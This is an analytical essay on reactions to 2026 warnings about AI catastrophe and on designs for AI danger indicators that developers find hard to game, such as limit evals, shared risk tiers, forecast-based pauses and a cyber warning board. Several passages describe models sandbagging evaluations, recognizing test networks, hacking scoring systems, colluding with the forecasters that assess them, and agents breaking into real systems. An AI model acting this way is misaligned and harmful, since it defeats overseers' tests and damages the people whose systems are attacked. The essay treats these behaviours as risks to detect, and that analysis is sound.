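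Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his call to slow down. He warned that in six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with him. The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

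The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Interia's Polish news report *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* says another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. The remaining 15% or so presumably did not know.

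It is tempting to conclude that the warnings frightened people, but the earlier polls asked different questions.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YouGov, 1,770 adults | 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | 56% were more concerned than excited about AI's growth |
| September 2026 | Public First, 2,064 adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |

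The October figure comes from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Concern appears to have risen by ten points from then to September, when it reached 63%. But someone who sees a "moderate" risk may not think that destruction is "likely". Counting only the 37% who saw a significant risk or near-certainty, concern fell by sixteen points. Sampling error in polls of this size is two or three points, so the wording matters far more than chance. To measure the effect of the September warnings, a pollster would have had to ask the same question before and after them.

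Many people already wanted strict rules before the September warnings. In June, 86% of voters polled for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The poll may overstate support, because the institute is an advocacy group and made people choose between two approaches.

In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were split almost evenly, 44% to 40%, while those on the left favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. The two groups disagreed much less about the danger of AI than about what to do, with 17% of each saying it would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

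People also kept using AI. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This need not be the puzzle SmarterArticles treats it as, since one person giving up chatbots would do almost nothing to reduce the chance of extinction. Voting differently or contacting representatives would be better evidence that people took the warnings seriously.

Polls also do not measure the danger itself. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* takes the Politico results as a sign of how deeply Americans dislike AI, but warns against treating majority opinion as a guide to reality. Most respondents had no special access to frontier models, so their answers probably reflected the warnings, incidents in the news and their general feelings about the industry.

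### METR's November finding

METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The report mostly affected people who already followed the subject, and thezvi writes that it led many to expect powerful AI sooner. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. The commentator Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's own data that the company's research could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

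thezvi was not surprised by the finding, and asked why others were. Anthropic had published similar figures itself, including an estimate of 1.7 times for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Given METR's wide margin of error, the two estimates hardly differ. Anyone who changed their mind a great deal was therefore probably responding to who had made the estimate, or to the news that METR had seen stronger evidence in private. This suggests that outside confirmation can make a warning more convincing even when it adds little to the number.

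The finding could also have frightened investors, because Anthropic was about to list its shares. But the company sold them above the planned price range, and they rose 17% on the first day. Buyers may have believed METR's report and seen it as a reason to buy, since faster progress should also bring better products.

Share prices are a particularly poor measure of belief in extinction. An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone has little reason to pay less for an AI company, because no other investment would be worth anything in that case either. Prices should respond more to the risk of smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that leads to lawsuits or a ban. Detecting this response would require comparing AI shares with similar shares in the hours after a warning. Journalists have made large claims about METR's influence on markets without making that comparison.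 *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in *The Star*, suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that METR's time-horizon chart is holding up the global stock market.

### Extraordinary claims and ordinary failures

Many people mocked the warnings. Sumner (2026) writes in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers* that laughing at the threat is the only acceptable position among fashionable people. Sceptics also have a serious argument, which starts from what the public can check.

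Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that talk of extinction distorts decisions because almost any measure seems acceptable by comparison. The probability should matter as much as the severity. If AI has a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected loss is 800 million lives. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. Both are worth preventing, but only the first would clearly justify stopping an industry, and a warning without evidence for its probability doesn't help anyone tell which case is closer to the truth.

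The article takes its standard of evidence from the Manhattan Project. In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, found that it could not, and tested the first bomb three years later. The article argues that Amodei's claim about the botnet should meet a similar standard, because most people cannot examine frontier models and have to trust the companies that build them.

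This demand is fair, but the comparison does not support carrying on as usual, because the physicists ruled out the catastrophe before they ran the test. If AI developers followed their example, they would have to show that a model could not take over the internet before building it, rather than leaving the public to prove that it could. Developers have no equation that would settle the matter. Much of the best evidence is also inside the companies, as METR's redacted report showed. The public has good reason to demand access to that evidence, and the lack of public evidence does little to show that the danger is small.

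Amodei's prediction will also be hard to test. He said that a swarm *could* be capable of the attack by some time between March and September 2027. If no botnet appears, he may have been wrong, or the agents may have had the ability but not used it. He could have made the claim much easier to check by naming a test that agents would pass by then.

The other main argument for calm is that recent incidents came from ordinary mistakes. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, says that the incidents resulted more from poor oversight and engineering than from mysterious new abilities, and that companies can prevent them with familiar measures such as isolation and constant monitoring. The agents' hacking methods were also mostly traditional, though faster or more sophisticated. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in supports the point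 about prevention, since the company thinks safeguards it already used for its products would have stopped the attack.

But OpenAI had those safeguards and failed to apply them to its tests. If a leading developer can make this mistake, it or another company could make a similar one with a more capable model. Amodei argued that a stronger swarm with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage. Sumner, who distrusts AI executives and thinks their products are often stupid, argued that even stupid machines can be deadly.

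The editorial also cites several reports to show that experts do not agree that extinction is likely. Experts do not agree that it is very unlikely either, so the lack of consensus supports neither side. Despite its call for calm, the editorial urges Congress to fund government testing of high-risk models and to make companies disclose dangerous abilities confidentially, which people who are worried about AI also want.

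### How readings change as people pass them on

Most people learn what an indicator shows from someone else's summary. Summaries of METR's time-horizon chart probably differ more from the original than those of any other AI indicator.

A Sky News report on Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), reported the doubling of task length as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months. The Star said an agent could complete the tasks "reliably", although a model fails about half the tasks at its 50% horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) complained that people were treating METR's first study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

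One of the main researchers behind the chart tried to correct such errors in a January note on its limitations. METR (2026) explains that doubling a model's time horizon does not double the amount of work it can automate, partly because its remaining failures may take people longer to fix. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon for software might have a horizon of only three to eight minutes for these screen-based tasks.

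The note also warned against caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. At the time, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, on its older set of tasks, ranged from under two hours to more than 20 hours. Yet The Star reports that AI companies have competed to outdo one another's scores, which makes sense as advertising even though the estimates are too imprecise to separate models that score so closely.

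These corrections had little visible effect. The METR researcher Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review, in an article published on 5 February, that people were "reading too much into the graph". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommended the article, and Thompson quotes her remark in his list of myths about the chart. Sky's report, published on 25 February, and The Star's, published in April, still present a simpler and more dramatic version first and explain the chart's limits only further down.

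Sceptics can misread METR's work too. In its 2025 randomized trial, software developers using AI tools thought they were about 20% faster but were 19% slower. The Star reports that sceptics took this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. Early in 2026, METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20% faster, so anyone still quoting the 2025 result would have the direction of the effect wrong.

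Witkin blames experts as well as journalists. He thinks the chart's popularity shows how easily flawed research can win over specialists when it makes their existing beliefs look rigorous. He may be right about its appeal, but the chart's critics also need to keep up with the trend it tracks. METR originally expected models to reach month-long tasks in 2030. If models could do week-long tasks in November 2026, and task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach month-long tasks by the middle of 2027.

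Some news reports changed the September poll's findings in similar ways. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is close to the result. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, turned it into a claim about fear, but Public First's figures were about risk, and a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified. Interia described the 63% as people who saw a serious threat, although that figure includes the 26% who had called the risk moderate.

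Headlines can mislead even when the article is careful. In November, Infobae ran a headline saying that Anthropic had not put the brakes on AI and that its models were advancing at double speed. The article gives METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, mentions the redactions, and reports that METR considered staff claims of working up to 12 times as fast to be very weak evidence. An organization that publishes a single number should expect headlines to leave out the error margin.

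### What governments did

President Trump at first rejected the September warnings. Interia reports that he called the fears a hoax. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Common Dreams attributes his position partly to a belief that AI is supporting the stock market and a worry that slowing AI would hurt the economy. On 29 September, about two weeks later, he and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

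Trump appears to have changed his mind, but he may have backed the accord because he gave up little by doing so, since nobody can enforce it. The accord followed the Hugging Face attack, several other incidents, the executives' appeals and the polls, so its date alone does not show which of them, if any, persuaded him.

Members of Congress proposed more ambitious measures, but Congress passed none of them in September. Two of the main bills, the Sanders–Casar ban and the Frontier Act, came before Coxon's resignation, so it cannot have prompted them. Two House members from different parties had proposed the Frontier Act in July to require transparency and independent evaluation from the largest developers. Common Dreams also describes a stronger bill from three senators, including the Republican leader John Thune, that would let the government block models it considered unsafe. Common Dreams'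 *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. But a new law was unlikely before January 2027 because the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had sent members home to campaign for the midterm elections, although more than 100 Democrats asked him to cancel the recess.

Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the poll, points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic slowed down together without a law requiring it, this could look like collusion between competitors under American antitrust rules. The companies could therefore agree with Amodei in public and still have a legal reason not to act together.

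Sanders wanted Trump to use a visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping, to agree on a pause in AI development, and compared such talks to Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, liked the comparison but wanted sanctions on China first. The visit produced two much weaker measures, a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, which the United States announced on 25 September, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be valuable in an emergency, even if the two countries never agree on how likely one is.

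Europe's response depended less on whether its leaders believed the latest warning, because the European Union's AI Office could demand information about a model without new legislation. The office gained its powers to investigate and fine developers in August, under a law that predates all three warnings. France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September, arranged an emergency session on AI. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, said that the world could not ignore concerns from people on the front line of AI development, and its human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for urgent international action. These appeals placed no new duty on any developer.

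No government appears to have tied any of these decisions to a published danger level. The closest case may be the US Commerce Department's order in June to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5, but the order did not depend on Anthropic's own danger level. Whether existing and proposed AI laws apply depends mostly on a model's computing power, a developer's size or an official's judgement. By contrast, some vaccine contracts took effect automatically when the World Health Organization raised its flu pandemic alert to phase 6 in 2009.

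Lawmakers have a good reason not to base laws on the companies' own risk levels. OpenAI, for example, defines "Critical", decides when a model meets the definition and can change it later. If a law imposed heavy duties on every Critical model, OpenAI would in effect decide when the law applied to it, and would have a strong reason not to use the label again.

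## What designs would make an indicator harder to game?

Lawmakers could rely on danger levels more safely if developers did not define the levels, run the tests and decide when to report the results. Several proposals would take some of that control away from developers, but all have drawbacks, and some create new ways to cheat.

### Tests as hard as the feared act

A developer can dispute what a high score on a virology quiz means, or train a model to score badly. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each capability threshold, which it calls a tripwire, with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could realistically run within about a year. In biology, an amateur would use the model's advice to complete a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. In cybersecurity, experts typical of a middle-ranking state's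 hacking programme would use the model to attack organizations that had agreed to take part.

A model might pass a limit eval and still be unable to cause a real-world catastrophe. But no harder test would be available to settle the question, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume the danger may well be real and add protections.

Limit evals are slow and expensive, so Karnofsky would use cheaper tests most of the time, choosing ones that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being able to pass the limit eval. Suppose also that models able to pass it fail the cheap test 2% of the time, and other models fail it 60% of the time. If the new model fails the cheap test, the chance that it could pass the limit eval drops below 1%. But if capable models deliberately fail the cheap test half the time, the chance drops only to 17%.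 Testers should therefore sometimes run the limit eval on models that failed the cheap test, or they may never learn that the cheap test has stopped working.

Karnofsky looks for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, would be a borderline case. He leaves open who would enforce the tripwires. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

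### Shared tiers with responses fixed in advance

Even with limit evals, each company could set its own threshold. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss risk tiers that all developers could share. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) recommends defining the tiers by expected harm instead of by ability alone, and deciding in advance how to respond to each one. For example, society might accept a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance.

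Nuclear regulators already set limits of this kind. In the United States, operators must show the regulator that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

The risk from an AI model is much harder to estimate. If the chance that a model enables a $100 billion cyberattack is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, the expected loss is between $100 million and $10 billion, a range that could cover several tiers. Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer, so that a model with a more uncertain risk must meet a stricter standard. This would give developers a reason to test thoroughly, because skipping a test would increase the uncertainty and could put the model in a higher tier. At present, a developer that skips a test just avoids a possible bad result. But with a buffer, harmless models could face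 heavy restrictions because nobody had studied them enough, which would be hardest on small developers.

Cybersecurity is probably the best place to start. Experts can already compare against records of past attacks, and AI will probably break into weak systems before strong ones, so minor harms should appear before major ones. For dangers that are harder to quantify, such as loss of control, Caputo and colleagues propose describing specific scenarios instead.

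A regulator could require particular safeguards or let developers choose their own, provided these bring the risk below the limit. Letting developers choose encourages cheaper safeguards, but it also lets them exaggerate how much their safeguards reduce risk. Suppose a developer has two filters that each stop 90% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, 1% of attacks get through, but if the same attacks defeat both, 10% do. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would understate the risk tenfold.

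*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies set the levels and the safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers with full access to their models. Developers could no longer change the levels themselves, but they could still lobby the agencies to do so.

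### Regulating by forecast

A capability test can detect a dangerous ability only after a model has it. This may be too late for AI that improves itself. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute warned, in a letter published on 30 November, that signs of self-improvement might appear only once it had begun.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes regulating developers according to forecasts instead. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. If the probability rose above a set limit, the developer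 would have to pause until the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

The questions would be as precise as those on a betting market. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 to the public before 1 June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. Forecasters estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. Suppose they estimate 0.5% without the safeguards and 0.1% with them. Under a limit of 0.2%, OpenAI could release the model only with the safeguards, which would reduce expected deaths from at least 5,000 to at least 1,000.

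Few people have both the information and the right incentives to make such forecasts. A developer's employees know the most but benefit from a low risk estimate, while its rivals benefit from a high one. Abaluck therefore prefers AI forecasters, built on models from different sources so that they are less likely to collude with the models they assess. Developers would not know which ones the agency was using. The forecasters would run on secure computers and release only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for regulators. A developer could still hide evidence from them, so Abaluck proposes heavy penalties, including criminal liability.

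AI forecasters also need to improve. Abaluck finds that the best ones are now about as accurate as the median member of the public, but less accurate than superforecasters, people with a proven record of good forecasts. He would use both until the AI systems match the superforecasters.

Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check for accuracy. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%. A forecaster who says 1% will get an average score of 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% will get 0.00998. The honest forecaster does only slightly better on average, and 99 times out of 100 there is no disaster and the one who understated the risk gets the better score. A high forecast may never be scored, because if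 it leads to a pause, the release it was about does not happen.

Abaluck would test the forecasters on related events that happen more often, such as security incidents and the benchmark results of unreleased models. This would expose incompetent forecasters, but a dishonest one could answer those questions accurately and lie only about catastrophes. Breaking a disaster into steps would help, since forecasters could check some of them within months, such as whether a model will pass a limit eval. Until forecasters have a good record on such steps, a high forecast is a better reason for an inspection than for an automatic halt.

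Abaluck leaves the exact limits for later research. He says a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action, but 10% is a thousand times the American limit for damage to a reactor core, so it is little help in deciding where to set the limit.

Anthropic has proposed a weaker rule based on predicted harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft bill, which the company has shared with members of Congress. Under it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing a disaster above the casualty or damage thresholds in California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the bill as summarized sets no minimum probability, so the judge would have to decide how likely the harm must be.

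### A global alert scale and a weekly council

Another idea is to copy DEFCON, the US military's scale of readiness for war, which runs from 5 (normal) to 1 (maximum). On a proposed "AI Development Readiness Condition" scale, 5 would mean that AI was at an early stage and 1 that it posed an imminent threat. A single worldwide scale would stop companies from each inventing labels that suited them. It would be easy to publish, but the proposal has no criteria for moving between levels and no one assigned to apply them. DEFCON works because military units have to follow orders, and nobody has that authority over the world's AI developers.

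A single number would also combine dangers that need different amounts of warning. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare suggests that a few weeks might have been enough for cyber defenders to prepare for Anthropic's Mythos, whereas vaccines and stockpiles take much longer. Supporters of the scale could create a separate one for each danger and let governments attach actions to the levels, but the result would be much like the shared tiers.

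In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council instead of a scale. Technical leaders from AI companies would meet intelligence and security officials every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what to do if it is true. Their classified assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests or call an emergency response. Easterly thinks this would need no new law or agency.

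The council would address the problem that each company sees only part of the evidence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a dangerous ability is spreading, and three companies each notice something that is three times as likely if the ability is spreading as if it isn't. If the three observations are independent, the chance rises to about 36%. If they all come from the same incident, it rises only to about 6%. A council could find out whether they came from the same incident, but an outsider reading three news reports might not. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that the incidents visible to the public may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

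A classified assessment would not be a public indicator, though the council could publish a level and keep the evidence secret. Asking for the most dangerous explanation every week would also produce many false alarms. Easterly would also have the council record the evidence against each scenario, which should help. The companies would still supply much of the information, and the official would answer to a president who might not want bad news.

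Deciding on responses in advance would also reduce the risk of overreaction. After Mythos, some US officials suggested very restrictive licensing for new models, according to Lawfare. They might have been less likely to do so if they had already agreed on a narrower response.

### When one developer's failed test binds the others

A developer that reports a dangerous result and pauses may lose customers to rivals that carry on. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that the rivals should pause too. If a model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and other developers would stop work on similar models. All of them would resume only after the failure had been investigated and the models had met a safety threshold.

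Developers could have a much stronger incentive to report a dangerous result if reporting it made their rivals pause too. Suppose that pausing costs a developer $1 billion in delayed sales, plus $3 billion in lost customers if its rivals don't pause. If it hides the result, it has a 20% chance of being caught and losing $10 billion, an expected cost of $2 billion. A developer that cares only about money would hide the result if it had to pause alone, at a cost of $4 billion, but report it if everyone else paused too, at a cost of $1 billion.

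But its rivals would now also lose money if it reported the result, so they might press it to keep quiet. Other developers might want to trigger a needless pause to catch up with the leader or hold back their competitors. Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the scheme, based on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, and the law. They think the shared auditor balances effectiveness and feasibility well. It would run the tests and notify every developer itself, so no company could suppress a result. They also think the law should eventually require such pauses.

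False alarms would be very expensive, because each could stop the whole industry. If five developers each ran four tests a year, and each test had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause in any given year would be 33%. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold, but dangerous models would then pass more often.

Alaga and Schuett do not define which models count as "similar", so a developer could avoid pausing by claiming that its own model was different. It could also keep improving its methods during a pause and make a sudden leap afterwards. Antitrust law is another obstacle. They suggest that separate contracts with an auditor might avoid it, but acknowledge that they are not antitrust experts.

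### A cyber warning level in detail

Suppose a country combined several of these ideas in a warning level for cyberattacks. An independent board, whose members served fixed terms and owned no shares in AI companies, would assign a level to each frontier model before release and at set points during training. The board would choose the testers and pay them from a levy on all developers, because auditors tend to be more honest when the companies they inspect don't hire them.

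The main input would be the model's success rate at attacking 40 simulated company networks, each with people defending it. The model would attack each network once, with its refusals removed and a large amount of computing power available. The board would never show the networks to developers and would replace ten of them every quarter. To allow for chance, it would set the level using the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate.

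| Level | Upper estimate of success | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10% | Ordinary release and monitoring |
| 2 | 10% to 25% | Monitor all use of tools, and warn operators of critical infrastructure 30 days before release |
| 3 | Over 25%, up to 50% | Give the full hacking ability only to approved defenders |
| 4 | Above 50% | Stop training and use until inspectors approve the containment |

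If a model took over six of the 40 networks, its success rate would be 15%, with an interval from 7% to 29%, and the upper estimate would put it at Level 3. With the same success rate on 200 networks, the upper estimate would be 21%, which would put it at Level 2. A developer that thought its level was too high could therefore pay for more testing. If three defenders spent two days on each network, the standard test would take 240 person-days, about a year's work for one person, and the larger test would take five times as much work.

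The second input would be reports of incidents and near misses. A model that attacked a real system without permission would go up one level. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes plans to look at how organizations could identify and report near misses, which could supply some of this evidence.

The board would also publish a record of its errors. Each year, it would give its testers 20 disguised models of known ability, ten of them dangerous, including some trained to underperform. If the testers rated three of the ten dangerous models too low, the board would report a miss rate of 30% and acknowledge that, with so few models, the true rate could be from 11% to 60%. It would also state how likely models at each level were to be involved in a real break-in within six months, then publish what happened.

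The board would demand more evidence to lower a model's level than to raise it, just as Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter threshold for resuming work than for pausing it. To lower a level, the board would require two successive quarterly tests in which the upper estimate was at least five percentage points below the line. An unchanged model could meet this standard if real companies improved their defences and the board updated its networks to match. A closed model could also go down one level if hired attackers failed to get past its safeguards for 90 days. An open-weight model could not go down this way, because its users can remove the safeguards.

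A developer could try to cheat by submitting one version of a model and releasing another, but inspectors could detect this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two versions. It would be harder to stop the developer from later selling software that made the same model better at hacking. If the new software raised the number of networks the model could take over from four to eight, the model should move from Level 2 to Level 3, but it would stay at Level 2 until somebody tested it again. The board would therefore have to repeat the test after every major software update.

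A model could recognize the artificial networks and deliberately underperform. If it could take over five networks, it would need to fail on only one to drop from Level 3 to Level 2. Using new networks and human defenders should make the test harder to recognize. Testers could also give a model extra training in hacking to see whether a hidden ability appeared. If a model broke into the scoring system instead of the network, the board should count this as a success.

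A government could pressure the board through its budget and appointments. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump sees AI as an engine for the stock market, so his administration might prefer low levels. Easterly (2026), in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*, reports that the White House scrapped an order asking companies to submit new models for government review, hours before Trump was due to sign it. He later signed one with a shorter review. Another government might want high levels, to justify new powers or punish a company it disliked.

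Officials could also change the level by changing what counts as an incident. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes the figure as a count of reports to the National Cyber Security Centre and notes that he gave no breakdown. Attacks may have risen that much, but organizations may also have reported more of them, or investigators may have begun to label more of them as AI-assisted. If the board applied one published definition to old and new reports alike, officials could not change the count just by relabeling incidents.
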